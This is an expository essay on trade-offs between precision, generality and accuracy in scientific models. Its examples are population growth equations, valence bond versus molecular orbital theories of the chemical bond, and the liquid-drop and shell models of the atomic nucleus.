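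Suppose ten animal populations grow exponentially, at yearly rates of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.19, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.48. An ecologist describes them with dN/dt = rN and must choose a range for r. The range determines which populations her model covers and how precise its forecasts are, since a population that starts with 1,000 animals has 1,000 × e^(10r) after ten years.

| Range for r (per year) | Populations that fit | Forecast after ten years |
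|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.12 | 1 | 3,320 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 3 | 2,718 to 4,482 |
| 0.10 to 0.18 | 3 | 2,718 to 6,050 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 7 | 1,649 to 20,086 |
| 0 to 0.50 | 10 | 1,000 to 148,413 |

The narrow range of growth rates, 0.10 to 0.15, fits three of the ecologist's ten populations. The wide range, 0.05 to 0.30, fits seven, but its highest forecast is twelve times its lowest. Narrowing the range from 0.10–0.18 to 0.10–0.15 excludes no more of her ten populations, because none grows at a rate between 0.15 and 0.18, but it does exclude possible populations, such as one that grows at 0.16.

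The proof holds only when one range lies inside the other. The range from 0.05 to 0.15 is a third as wide as the range from 0.20 to 0.50, but it fits five of the populations, while the wider range fits three. A precise description can therefore be more general than a vague one, depending on where their ranges fall.

### Accuracy against generality

The proof concerns precision, not accuracy, so it does not show that general models must be inaccurate. The statement that a population's rate lies between 0.05 and 0.30 is imprecise but true of seven populations. Widening a range never makes a true statement false. Generality conflicts with accuracy only when a scientist wants one precise description to fit many targets that differ.

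The average growth rate of the ten populations is 0.18. If the ecologist uses this rate for all of them, she forecasts 6,050 animals in each after ten years. The slowest-growing population will have 1,221 animals and the fastest 121,510, so her forecast is about five times too high for one and twenty times too low for the other. Had all ten rates been between 0.17 and 0.19, no forecast would have been wrong by more than about 11 percent. The equation and its generality would have been the same, and only the variation among the populations would have been smaller.

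Matthewson's later paper, *Tradeoffs in Model-Building* (2011), centres on this point. He observed that Levins's trade-offs noticeably affected population biology but not other sciences, and he looked for the explanation in what each science studies. Physicists can specify the mass of the electron to ten digits, and the figure will apply to every electron because all electrons have the same mass. No two deer populations have the same combination of food, predators, diseases and weather, and these factors affect one another.

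Elliott-Graves describes a tension between applying a model widely and applying it well. To cover many ecological systems, a modeller keeps the factors the systems share and omits those peculiar to each. But in ecology the peculiar factors often affect how a system behaves, so the model's predictions for particular systems get worse. Her extreme case is the exponential growth equation. Ecologists can apply it to every population, since every population has a growth rate, but it works well only for bacteria in a laboratory, and only for a limited time.

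Her main example of a general model is the logistic equation, in which growth slows as a population approaches the largest number its environment can support. In the 1920s Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted its S-shaped curve to the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut and to fruit flies in a laboratory, and Pearl came to regard it as a general law. In 1920 they had forecast that the population of the United States would level off at about 197 million, but it passed 200 million in 1967 and kept growing. The equation fitted past data from very different populations but did not account for later changes in births, immigration and farming.

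A simpler, more general model can still be the better predictor when measurements are poor and the targets are similar. For example, ten other populations might have true rates that typically differ from their average by only 0.01, while the ecologist's estimate for each is typically off by 0.05 because animals are hard to count. If she uses a separate estimate for each population, her typical error is 0.05. If she averages the estimates and uses one shared rate for all ten, the chance errors largely cancel and her typical error falls to about 0.02. But for the ten populations in the table, whose rates typically differ from their average by about 0.14, sharing one rate would raise her typical error from 0.05 to 0.14.

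Levins gave practical reasons why detail can make predictions worse. Modellers usually start with the variables they know best, so the ones they add later tend to be harder to measure. A model of an epidemic, for example, may have to include how medical bureaucracies react to it. Each added parameter can also make the outcome more sensitive to small errors in the others, in the extreme case producing chaos. He observed in 1993 that very large models of the world economy, of epidemics and of biomes (regions such as grassland or tundra) had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simpler ones. He was judging the models of his time, and better data and computers could change that judgement, but noisy measurements would still affect predictions wherever data are scarce.

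### Testing a model against applying it widely

All these trade-offs concern how a model relates to its target. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have neglected conflicts that arise from scientists' limited data and tools. Modellers want parameters they can measure, so that they can use experiments to build and test the model. They also want to use the model in many contexts. Rice argues that succeeding at one aim tends to make the other harder.

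One reason is that ecologists want to understand patterns that cover many species, large areas and decades or centuries. Their experiments, as Stuart Pimm wrote in 1991, generally cover some square metres, and a ten-year study counts as long. Another reason is that a model applies widely by leaving out differences between systems, and these are often what an experimenter can manipulate.

Rice illustrates both sides of the conflict with examples from evolutionary biology. Kenneth Wilson wanted to know which of several models best predicts how many eggs a beetle lays on a seed. The larvae feed inside the seed for about 26 days, and they compete more for food when there are more of them. Wilson ran eight laboratory experiments, measuring effects including how competition changes the beetles' weight and how weight changes the number of eggs they later lay. He could then compare the models' parameters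 and predictions with his data. But the data came from one population of one species and described its short-term features, so models that use these measurements are hard to apply to other insects.

Fisher made the opposite choice. He defined the fitness of a trait as the rate, per head, at which its carriers increase or decrease. This allowed him to prove a theorem about natural selection that he intended for any population. He admitted that nobody would ever have the figures needed to calculate the genetic changes under way in a real population, partly because the possible combinations of genes often outnumber the organisms.

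Accuracy, precision and generality do not always conflict. Physicists who study materials often use quantities at an intermediate scale, between single particles and the whole object, which describe how groups of particles are correlated. These quantities last long enough to measure with X-ray and neutron scattering, whereas many smaller-scale quantities die away too quickly. The intermediate-scale quantities also depend little on what happens at the smallest scale, so the same model works for many materials. For this reason Rice calls the conflict a tendency and not a strict limit.

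Matthewson and Weisberg's proof doesn't cover this conflict. A parameter that is easy to measure need not be precise, and scientists apply models to systems that violate their assumptions, as when they use the ideal gas law for a real gas. Rice's explanation of why the aims conflict is plausible, but his three cases illustrate how they can conflict without showing how often they do. The conflict also depends on the available instruments, and a new method of measurement could remove it in a particular field. It therefore supports using several models for now more clearly than it supports using them permanently.

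### From a conflict of virtues to several models

Weisberg justifies using several models on the grounds that no single model has the most of every virtue. This justification is insufficient because scientists rarely need the most of any virtue, and one compromise model may have enough of each.

Suppose a wildlife manager wants a ten-year forecast whose highest figure is at most twice its lowest. If she needs this for only three of the ten populations, she can use the range from 0.10 to 0.15 and needs no other model. If she needs it for seven, no single range will work, because a forecast that precise requires a range no wider than about 0.07, and no range that narrow includes more than four of the ten. Whether she can compromise therefore depends on how much of each virtue she needs, as well as on whether a trade-off exists. Rice notes that a modeller who faces a trade-off can build several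 models, but can also build one that serves some aims and sacrifices others, or one that balances the aims without doing best on any. Veit argues that the diversity of models in science makes it untenable to insist on a single model. That diversity is good evidence that scientists want many things, but it doesn't show that their models have to contradict one another.

The manager who needs all ten populations can instead keep the equation dN/dt = rN with r left open and list the measured rate of each population alongside it. This gives her generality from the equation and precision from the rates. The resulting eleven descriptions are compatible, because each filled-in equation is a special case of the general one and describes a different population. This is how Orzack and Sober could regard the loss of generality from filling in numbers as trivial. Matthewson and Weisberg's proof correctly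 shows that no single filled-in description can provide both generality and precision, but that is not a reason to adopt assumptions that contradict one another.

Levins used insets himself. His general models represent many conditions only as a single quantity, the uncertainty of the environment. Seasons that vary from year to year, patchy surroundings and scarce food all increase it. A biologist cannot tell from the uncertainty alone which condition caused it, so Levins added subordinate models to connect the conditions to the uncertainty. He called the whole collection a cluster and held that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. Some models in a cluster are nested in this way, some cover different aspects of a problem, and some are alternatives for the same phenomena. Only the alternatives have to make different assumptions about the same thing, and Levins wanted them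 chiefly as checks on one another.

A conflict between accuracy, precision and generality therefore justifies incompatible models only if the detailed model is not a special case of the general one and scientists still need what each model leaves out. Biology has pairs of models like this. An optimality model, which describes optimal behaviour, treats offspring as copies of their parents, so the best type of animal eventually takes over. Suppose the best type is the one that carries both variants of some gene. If the animals mate at random, the share born with both is 2pq, as in the Hardy-Weinberg model, where p and q are the frequencies of the two variants, and 2pq is never more than half. The optimality model therefore predicts that all the animals will be of the best type, while the genetic model predicts that at least half of the newborn will not be.

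A biologist can apply the optimality model to many species without knowing their genes. She needs the genetic model when inheritance keeps a population from reaching the best state. Knowing more about the genes would let her use the genetic model more often. But that model takes the success of each type as given, so she would still need another way to find out why one type does better than the rest.

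## Two theories of the chemical bond

Valence bond (VB) theory and molecular orbital (MO) theory both describe how electrons hold the atoms of a molecule together. Both are approximations to quantum mechanics, and in their simplest forms neither is a special case of the other. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule, but physicists could not solve it exactly for molecules with more than one electron. Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that exact calculation leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted in Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*). He hoped for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex systems without too much computation, and within a few years chemists had VB and MO theory.

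Shaik, Danovich and Hiberty (2021), in *Valence Bond Theory*, trace VB theory to 1916, when the American chemist Gilbert Lewis proposed that two atoms form a bond by sharing a pair of electrons. Nobody could explain why two negatively charged particles would pair up until 1927, when the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule. In 1931 Linus Pauling and John Slater separately extended the treatment to larger molecules. Scientists who studied the light that molecules absorb and emit developed MO theory during the same period. From 1928 Friedrich Hund and Robert Mulliken assigned a molecule's electrons to states that can spread over all its atoms, much as physicists already assigned an atom's electrons to states around its nucleus.

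### The hydrogen molecule

A hydrogen molecule has two nuclei, A and B, and two electrons, 1 and 2. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons by a wavefunction, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of them. The square of that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. An orbital is a wavefunction for a single electron. Let a be the orbital of a hydrogen atom at A, and b the same orbital at B. Then a(1) means that electron 1 is in orbital a.

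When the atoms are far apart, each has one electron, and a(1)b(2) describes this. But electrons are indistinguishable, so b(1)a(2), in which they have changed places, is an equally good description. Heitler and London added the two and used the sum at every distance:

VB: a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)

This formula and the ones below omit constant factors and the electrons' spins, which point in opposite directions in both theories. Chemists call terms like these covalent because each atom has one electron.

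In MO theory, one first builds an orbital for the whole molecule, a + b, in which an electron spreads over both nuclei. Both electrons then go into it:

MO: [a(1) + b(1)][a(2) + b(2)] = a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2) + a(1)a(2) + b(1)b(2)

The first two terms are the VB function. The other two are ionic terms, in which both electrons are on one atom, leaving a negative ion and a bare nucleus. All four terms have equal weight in the MO function, so half of it is ionic. The VB function has no ionic terms. In the MO function, the position of one electron doesn't depend on the position of the other, so they are on the same atom half the time. Real electrons repel each other, so this happens less often, but it does happen. Shaik and Hiberty (2004), in *Valence Bond Theory, Its History, Fundamentals, and Applications*, put the ionic share of a typical bond between two identical atoms at about 25 percent.

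Both functions predict a bond, whose strength is the binding energy, the energy released when two separate atoms join at their best distance. With the orbitals of free hydrogen atoms, the MO function gives 2.70 electronvolts (eV) and the VB function 3.14 eV. The experimental value is 4.75 eV, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Hydrogen molecule*. The predicted distances between the nuclei are 0.85 and 0.87 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the measured distance is 0.74. Most of the VB bond comes from letting the electrons change places. Pan and Frenking (2021) note in *A Critical Look at Linus Pauling's Influence* that if the two atoms were ordinary clouds of charge, their attraction would be only about 0.4 eV.

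The calculated bond energies depend on the orbitals used. The MIT notes replace the hydrogen orbitals with sums of bell-shaped curves, which computers handle more easily, and obtain 5.0 eV for MO and 5.2 eV for VB, so VB still gives the stronger bond. Both values are too high, mainly because the curves describe a lone atom less accurately than the molecule, which exaggerates the energy released when the atoms join.

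The two theories disagree much more when the atoms separate. A real hydrogen molecule separates into two neutral atoms, as the VB function predicts. The MO molecule does not "dissociate properly" (LibreTexts, *Which Is Better MO or VB*), because the MO function gives its ionic terms half the weight at any distance and so predicts a bare nucleus and a negative ion half the time. Putting both electrons into one free-atom orbital raises the energy by 17.0 eV, so the MO energy ends up 8.5 eV above that of two hydrogen atoms.

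### Two electrons on two sites

The two-site Hubbard model allows the same comparison with simple arithmetic. It is a small version of the model that the physicist John Hubbard proposed in 1963 for electrons in solids. Its two sites stand for the atoms, and they hold two electrons of opposite spin. The quantity t measures how easily an electron hops from one site to the other, and U is the energy added when both electrons are on the same site. The energy is zero when each site has one electron and there is no hopping.

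Let C be the covalent state, with one electron on each site, and I the ionic state, with both electrons on the left or both on the right in equal shares. Any mixture cC + dI, where c² + d² = 1, has the energy

E = Ud² − 4tcd.

The first term is the energy added by repulsion, which rises with the ionic share d². The second is the energy reduction from hopping, which requires both covalent and ionic states because each hop turns one into the other.

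The MO state has equal parts of C and I, so c and d are both 1/√2, and its energy is U/2 − 2t. The VB state is C alone, so its energy is 0. The exact state is the mixture with the lowest energy, which is

E = (U − √(U² + 16t²))/2.

| Repulsion U | MO energy | VB energy | Exact energy | Ionic share of the exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | −1.5t | 0 | −1.56t | 38% |
| 4t | 0 | 0 | −0.83t | 15% |
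| 12t | 4t | 0 | −0.32t | 3% |

When repulsion is weak, the exact state is nearly an even mixture and the MO energy is only 4 percent off. When repulsion is strong, the electrons almost never share a site. The MO energy is then far too high, above that of two separate atoms, while the VB state describes the electrons' positions almost correctly. At U = 4t, both theories give an energy of zero, although the true energy is −0.83t.

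The VB column contains zeros because the orbitals on the two sites don't overlap in this model, so the covalent state has no binding of its own. All the binding in the model comes from mixing in some of the ionic state. Real hydrogen orbitals do overlap, and VB theory predicts a bond there, with a binding energy of 3.14 eV even without ionic terms.

Pulling two atoms apart lowers t, because hopping becomes harder, but leaves U unchanged. Stretching a bond therefore corresponds to moving down the table. When t reaches zero, the MO energy is U/2. For hydrogen this is half of 17.0 eV, the same error as before.

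### How the two theories become one

Each function can be improved by adding what it lacks. For VB, this means adding the ionic terms with an adjustable weight μ:

[a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)] + μ[a(1)a(2) + b(1)b(2)]

For MO, it means using the molecule's second orbital, a − b, which has a higher energy. Putting both electrons into this orbital gives a second configuration, or assignment of electrons to orbitals:

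[a(1) − b(1)][a(2) − b(2)] = a(1)a(2) + b(1)b(2) − a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

Subtracting λ times this from the original MO function leaves

(1 + λ)[a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)] + (1 − λ)[a(1)a(2) + b(1)b(2)].

Apart from a constant factor, this is the improved VB function with μ = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 0 gives the simple MO function, and setting it to 1 gives the simple VB function. In the two-site model at U = t, the best values are μ = 0.78 and λ = 0.12, a small correction to MO and a large one to VB. At U = 12t they are μ = 0.16 and λ = 0.72, so the correction to VB is now the small one.

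For hydrogen, the improved function raises the binding energy only to about 3.2 eV. Also letting the atomic orbitals shrink to suit the molecule raises it to about 4.0 eV. Getting closer to the measured value requires a different kind of function. Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University describe one with 13 terms that includes the distance between the two electrons and gives 4.72 eV. A 40-term version published in 1960 was at least as accurate as the measurements.

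The convergence holds for larger molecules too. Slater in 1932, and John Van Vleck and Albert Sherman in 1935, pointed out that the two methods lead to the same result if carried far enough. In 1985 Philippe Hiberty and Gilles Ohanessian rewrote an improved MO function for benzene in VB terms and obtained the same function others had calculated directly by VB theory.

Chemists rarely carry either theory to the limit where the two agree. In *A Conversation on VB vs MO Theory* (Hoffmann, Shaik and Hiberty 2003), Roald Hoffmann, who shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his MO work on chemical reactions, accepted that the theories are equivalent for hydrogen. For anything larger, he said, they differ at the simplest level, which is the level chemists find useful. Hiberty replied that one can turn the spread-out orbitals of a simple MO function into orbitals that each sit on one bond or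 one atom, without changing the function, and that the result looks very like the VB picture. Both are right, since the MO function contains a picture of separate bonds but still has too many ionic terms. This leaves open in what sense two models with a common limit are incompatible.

### Oxygen, methane and benzene

VB theory dominated chemistry until the mid-1950s, when MO theory replaced it. Mulliken later said that Pauling had set back the understanding of the chemical bond by fifteen years. Introductory textbooks now often present VB theory as useful but wrong, which Galbraith, Shaik and colleagues (2021) complain about in *Valence Bond and Molecular Orbital*. Three molecules recur in the argument, and Sason Shaik and Hiberty, leading practitioners of VB theory, have responded to the textbooks' claims about each. Gernot Frenking is one of the theory's critics.

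A magnet attracts oxygen because two of the molecule's electrons are unpaired and have parallel spins. In 1929 John Lennard-Jones showed that MO theory easily accounts for this. The last two electrons go into two orbitals of equal energy, and they repel each other least if each takes its own orbital and their spins are parallel. The usual VB recipe pairs as many electrons as possible, which gives a double bond and no unpaired electrons, so it predicts that a magnet should not attract oxygen. Galbraith and colleagues quote a textbook that concludes "this simple valence bond picture can't be right".

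Shaik and colleagues reply that the error comes from the rule of pairing every electron. In 1931 Pauling described oxygen with two three-electron bonds, each with one unpaired electron. In valence bond theory, pairing every electron creates a bond in one plane of the molecule but puts four electrons in the plane at right angles to it, where their repulsion more than cancels that bond. Two three-electron bonds avoid this repulsion, and even a rough calculation on paper shows that they have the lower energy.

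Pan and Frenking are not persuaded, because they regard Pauling's structure as an after-the-fact description with a new kind of bond added for the purpose. Shaik and Hiberty themselves note that Pauling preferred the structure without saying why. The later calculation shows that VB theory doesn't contradict the magnetism of oxygen, but the VB explanation still came after the observation. In 2003 Hoffmann withdrew the word "failures", and added that chemists could have reached such conclusions with VB theory but had not.

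Methane has one carbon atom joined to four hydrogen atoms by four identical bonds. In photoelectron spectroscopy, light knocks electrons out of molecules, and researchers measure how much energy this takes. Methane's spectrum has two peaks, at about 14 and 23 eV, and the first is three times as strong as the second. This directly matches MO theory, in which the eight bonding electrons occupy three orbitals of equal energy and one of lower energy. Critics of VB theory argue that four identical bonds should give a single peak.

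The reply is that the experiment does not measure the energy of a bond. It measures the difference in energy between methane and the charged molecule that remains when an electron has gone. The missing electron could have come from any of the four bonds, so the state of the charged molecule must combine all four possibilities. Suppose that removing an electron from one particular bond would cost an energy e, and that any two of the four possibilities mix with strength m. The four combinations then have the energies

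e + 3m (once) and e − m (three times).

With e at 16.25 eV and m at 2.25 eV, these are 23 and 14 eV. Because e and m were fitted to the peaks, this calculation does not predict where the peaks lie. But the pattern of one and three follows from the molecule's symmetry alone. The objection therefore fails, although MO theory reaches the answer in one fewer step.

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, each with a hydrogen atom attached. In the nineteenth century August Kekulé drew it with alternating single and double bonds. The double bonds can be placed in two ways, but all six carbon–carbon bonds are equally long, and benzene is less reactive than either drawing suggests. VB theory describes the molecule as a mixture of the two drawings, called resonance. Galbraith and colleagues argue that resonance was part of VB theory from the start, and that many textbooks wrongly treat it as a correction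 that makes a faulty theory agree with experiment. An electron in the ring is equally likely to pair with the neighbour on either side, so both pairings belong in the wavefunction.

VB theory had more trouble with cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms. Early VB calculations predicted that it would gain more from resonance than benzene does, but when chemists eventually made it, with great effort, it proved extremely reactive. In 1931 Erich Hückel had worked out a simple MO treatment of rings that considers only the electrons that can move around the ring, one for each carbon atom. In a separate double bond, each of the two electrons lowers the energy by 1 unit, so benzene's six electrons would lower it by 6 units in three separate double bonds. In the ring, two electrons occupy an orbital where each lowers the energy by 2 units, and the other four occupy two orbitals where each lowers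 it by 1 unit, for a total of 8 units. The extra 2 units explain benzene's stability. In cyclobutadiene, two electrons lower the energy by 2 units each and the other two don't change it, so the total is 4 units, the same as in two separate double bonds.

Shaik and colleagues accept that this prediction was wrong and trace the error to the missing ionic terms. George Wheland, who had worked with Pauling on benzene, suspected this in the 1930s. A 1977 VB calculation for benzene gave the two covalent Kekulé structures only 22 percent of the weight and the ionic structures 68 percent. VB calculations that include the ionic terms also rank the two molecules correctly. Shaik and colleagues add that Hückel was partly lucky. His function for cyclobutadiene corresponds to a single drawing with fixed double bonds, which is wrong for a square ring. A later single-configuration MO treatment wrongly predicted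 that the molecule's lowest state is magnetic, while covalent VB theory correctly predicts that it is not.

These cases show that for magnetism, spectra and the stability of rings, the simplest MO model usually gives the right answer in fewer steps. Hiberty conceded part of this when he said that the VB derivation of Hückel's rule is less direct. The cases do not show that VB theory is false and MO theory true, because the disagreement in each is between simplified versions, and the VB version can in principle be corrected.

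### What chemists use each theory for

At the end of the 2003 conversation, the three chemists each described what the other side's theory does well. Shaik and Hiberty recommended MO theory for large molecules and for any problem in which the spread of electrons over many atoms matters. One example is ferrocene, an iron atom between two flat rings of five carbon atoms. Pan and Frenking note that Pauling suggested 560 resonance structures for it in his book, while a single orbital diagram shows the main features of its bonding. MO theory also makes spectra easier to interpret. Chemists use it to predict the shapes of the molecules that some reactions produce, following rules based on orbital symmetry that Hoffmann and Robert Woodward published in 1965.

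Hoffmann recommended VB theory for questions about how electrons move during a reaction. A chemist can use it to follow how the covalent and ionic structures change in importance as one bond breaks and another forms. Shaik developed this into a method for estimating a reaction's energy barrier from simple properties of the starting molecules. In many reactions of molecules with unpaired electrons, for example, the barrier depends on the energy needed to uncouple the two electrons in the bond that breaks.

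The oxygen atom in a water molecule has two nonbonding pairs of electrons. In the usual MO picture, these pairs occupy orbitals of different shapes and energies. Chemists can also add and subtract these orbitals to get two identical ones that stick out like a rabbit's ears. Hiberty and Braïda, in *Pleading for a Dual Molecular-Orbital/Valence-Bond Culture*, show that both sets of orbitals give exactly the same wavefunction. The spectrum of water has a separate peak for each of the unequal orbitals, so the MO picture explains it directly. In ice, each oxygen atom attracts hydrogen atoms from two neighbouring molecules in two equivalent directions, and the rabbit ears point in nearly those directions. Either set of orbitals can explain both the spectrum and the directions in ice, but with each set one of the explanations takes more work.

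Computing time also affects the choice. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the time needed for VB calculations grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so they will never be practical for most molecules of interest. Shaik and colleagues are more hopeful. Programs can now treat 26 electrons in 26 orbitals by VB theory, and for some excited states of small molecules, fewer than ten VB structures have matched MO calculations with tens of millions of configurations. MO calculations are still far more common, partly because good software for them appeared decades earlier. Many chemists use both theories without calculating. NC State's *Describing Chemical Bonds*, an organic chemistry textbook chapter, mostly uses VB theory because it is easier to visualize, and describes chemists as using the two interchangeably "depending on the circumstances".

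### Can a rougher model explain better?

Computers can now calculate the energies of small molecules far more accurately than either simple theory can. In a 1960 speech that Hendry describes, the British chemist Charles Coulson explained why he did not want chemists to stop using the simple theories, even for these molecules. Chemists want to know why the bond in hydrogen fluoride is strong and the bond between two fluorine atoms is weak. Coulson said that a computer calculation showing that the first bond's energy is larger is "merely a confirmation of experiment". An explanation has to mention things such as the repulsion between electrons that don't take part in the bond, or the bond's ionic character.

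Hoffmann has long argued along the same lines. In the conversation he complained that some chemists think theory is computation and call it physical insight. He wanted theories that provide a good story and that anyone can carry from one problem to the next. He thought the rules he and Woodward devised were influential because any intelligent graduate student could apply them.

Weisberg (2004), in *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation*, defended Hoffmann's preference by appealing to the trade-off between precision and generality. Chemists usually want to explain a pattern across many molecules, so they can accept less precision. Hückel's rule, for example, holds that a ring is especially stable if the number of electrons that can move around it is 2, 6, 10 or any other number of the form 4n + 2. In the 1950s and 1960s chemists tested the rule by making charged rings of three, five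 and seven carbon atoms, and those with the right number of electrons were stable. Chemists could not have predicted the stability of the seven-carbon ring from the exact energy of benzene.

Generality alone cannot be the reason to prefer Hückel's rule, since Schrödinger's equation covers every molecule. But each solution of the equation describes only one molecule, and a list of accurate energies for a hundred rings would show which were stable without showing what the stable ones had in common. A chemist could search the list for the pattern, but to state it she would have to count the electrons that move around each ring, which requires the orbitals of the simplified model or something like them. Weisberg's argument is convincing if it is read this way. It supports keeping a simplified model beside the accurate calculations. Whether chemists need two simplified models depends on whether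 different patterns are visible in each, and the strengths that Hoffmann, Shaik and Hiberty found in the two theories suggest that they are.

Slater took the opposite view, although he had helped to create VB theory. In Hendry's account, he regarded VB and MO theory as two approximations that scientists could in principle do without. On this view, quantum mechanics explains chemical bonds, and a simplified treatment is legitimate only as a stand-in for the exact one. A chemist may therefore use a feature of a model in an explanation only if the exact treatment shares it. Since VB and MO theory agree in the exact limit, Slater's position implies that chemists should ignore them wherever they differ. Late in life he said he had always discarded models he could not derive from fundamental theory. Coulson agreed that the theories meet in the limit, but he thought that each gave its own qualitative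 understanding before that point.

Slater's rule is sound for some conclusions. In the hydrogen molecule, the MO function puts both electrons on the same atom half the time, and the VB function never does. Both figures are wrong, so an explanation based on either would be mistaken. The same caution applies to the number of bonds in a molecule of two carbon atoms. Hiberty and Braïda describe how Zhang and colleagues rearranged the orbitals of an accurate wavefunction for this molecule and found a triple bond plus a weak fourth one. Pan and Frenking cite an experiment suggesting that the main contribution is a double bond. If rearranging orbitals changes the apparent number of bonds but leaves the wavefunction unchanged, quantum mechanics may not determine that number.

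But Slater's rule lets chemists keep some of the results on which the simple theories differ. In the two-site model, the exact solution is close to the MO energy when electrons hop easily and to the VB state when they repel each other strongly. A chemist following the rule may therefore use MO theory to explain a bond at its normal length and VB theory to explain how it breaks.

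## When models of one thing are really incompatible

In their simplest forms, valence bond and molecular orbital theory contradict each other, but they agree when chemists develop them fully. Whether they count as incompatible therefore depends on how the term is defined.

### Four senses of incompatibility

Two models of one target can conflict in at least four ways:

- They may rest on contradictory assumptions, which cannot all be true of the target.
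- They may make contradictory predictions, which are different answers to the same question about the target.
- They may give contradictory accounts of what the target is, so that they disagree about what it consists of or how its parts behave, and not just about a number.
- They may contradict each other only if someone reads each model as wholly true, and not if she takes from each only what it is good for.

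Models with contradictory assumptions don't always make contradictory predictions. In *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), edited by Massimi and McCoy, Rice describes two ways of simulating tissue. Some simulations give every cell a fixed shape and size, while others, which biologists call Potts models, let cells change shape as they press against their neighbours. A biologist who only wants to know how fast the tissue grows might get the same answer from both. But if two models make contradictory predictions, and the calculations contain no mistakes or rough approximations, the models' assumptions cannot all be true.

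Whether two maps contradict each other can depend on how people read them. As Chakravartty (2010) notes in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, the Mercator projection shows the shapes of land masses fairly well and their relative sizes badly, while the Peters projection does the opposite. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is really fourteen times larger. Someone who believed everything on both maps would contradict herself about almost every country, but she can avoid this by taking shapes from the Mercator map and sizes from the Peters map. This works because the land has a shape and size of its own, and she knows which map distorts which.

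### Are valence bond and molecular orbital theory rivals?

Two models can contradict each other even when the methods for improving them are compatible. Archimedes estimated π by drawing one polygon inside a circle and another around it. For a circle of diameter 1, the inner hexagon has a perimeter of 3 and the outer hexagon one of about 3.46, so the two estimates contradict each other. With 96 sides they are about 3.141 and 3.143. The methods are compatible because adding more sides brings both estimates as close to π as anyone likes.

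Valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory start from incompatible simple models, which make different predictions about how often both electrons are on the same atom, how strong the bond is, and what remains when the atoms separate. The theories are still compatible as methods, because chemists who refine either one far enough reach the same wavefunction.

It is less clear that valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory contradict each other about what a molecule is. Valence bond theory describes pairs of electrons in separate bonds, and molecular orbital theory describes electrons spread over the whole molecule. But chemists can turn spread-out orbitals into separate ones without changing the wavefunction, so this difference is partly a matter of description. How often both electrons in a bond are near the same nucleus does not depend on this choice of description.

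Some philosophers would deny that even the simple models conflict. They appeal to perspectivism, a view Ronald Giere developed in 2006. It holds that a model always represents its target from the viewpoint of some theory and for some purpose. Each model is therefore partial, and two partial descriptions can both be right, like descriptions of the front and back of a house. On this argument, anyone who sees a contradiction between valence bond and molecular orbital theory has misunderstood what models are for.

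The simple valence bond function for the hydrogen molecule implies that the two electrons are never on the same atom, while the molecular orbital function implies that they are on the same atom half the time. Because the functions disagree about the same feature, the two theories can't be reconciled by arguing that each describes what the other leaves out.

Chemists can also use these contradictory models without contradicting themselves, because they believe neither figure. They know from more exact calculations that the true value lies in between, and they know which results of each simple model to trust.

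### Two models of the atomic nucleus

An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. Peierls (1959), in *The Atomic Nucleus*, observed that different approaches to the nucleus suggest different pictures of it. The philosopher Margaret Morrison later counted more than thirty models of the nucleus and argued that their basic assumptions conflict, discussing the liquid-drop and shell models in particular.

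The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid in which each nucleon attracts only its near neighbours. Physicists use it to calculate the binding energy B, the energy needed to pull all the nucleons apart. For a nucleus of A nucleons, Z of them protons, with even numbers of both protons and neutrons, one common version is

B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A + 11.18/√A,

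in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Physicists chose the five constants to fit measured energies. The term in A grows with the volume of the drop. The term in A^(2/3) is a deduction for the nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the term in Z² is a deduction for the electrical repulsion between protons. The remaining terms come from quantum effects that favour equal numbers of protons and neutrons, and nucleons in pairs.

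The model explains why splitting a heavy nucleus releases energy. When uranium-236 splits into two equal halves, their larger combined surface adds 177 MeV, but the protons in one half are far from those in the other, which reduces the energy of their repulsion by 360 MeV. With a small contribution from pairing, the formula gives a release of 185 MeV. The measured release is about 200 MeV, including the later decay of the fragments.

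For some nuclei, though, the formula falls short by much more than usual:

| Nucleus | Protons | Neutrons | Drop formula (MeV) | Measured (MeV) | Shortfall (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron-56 | 26 | 30 | 490.6 | 492.3 | 2 |
| Tin-132 | 50 | 82 | 1,085.6 | 1,102.8 | 17 |
| Lead-208 | 82 | 126 | 1,624.4 | 1,636.4 | 12 |
| Uranium-236 | 92 | 144 | 1,792.6 | 1,790.4 | −2 |

Nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually tightly bound. Physicists call these magic numbers, and tin-132 and lead-208 have magic numbers of both. The liquid-drop formula has no term that singles out these numbers.

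The shell model explains why some nuclei are tightly bound. It treats each nucleon as moving in the average pull of all the others, rather than interacting with them individually. According to EBSCO's reference article on nuclear models, physicists would have to consider every pair of nucleons without this simplification, and the problem would be nearly impossible to solve. Quantum mechanics allows a nucleon in such a pull only certain energies, and no two protons or two neutrons can occupy the same state, so each energy level holds a fixed number of nucleons. A nucleus is tightly bound when its nucleons exactly fill the levels below a large energy gap.

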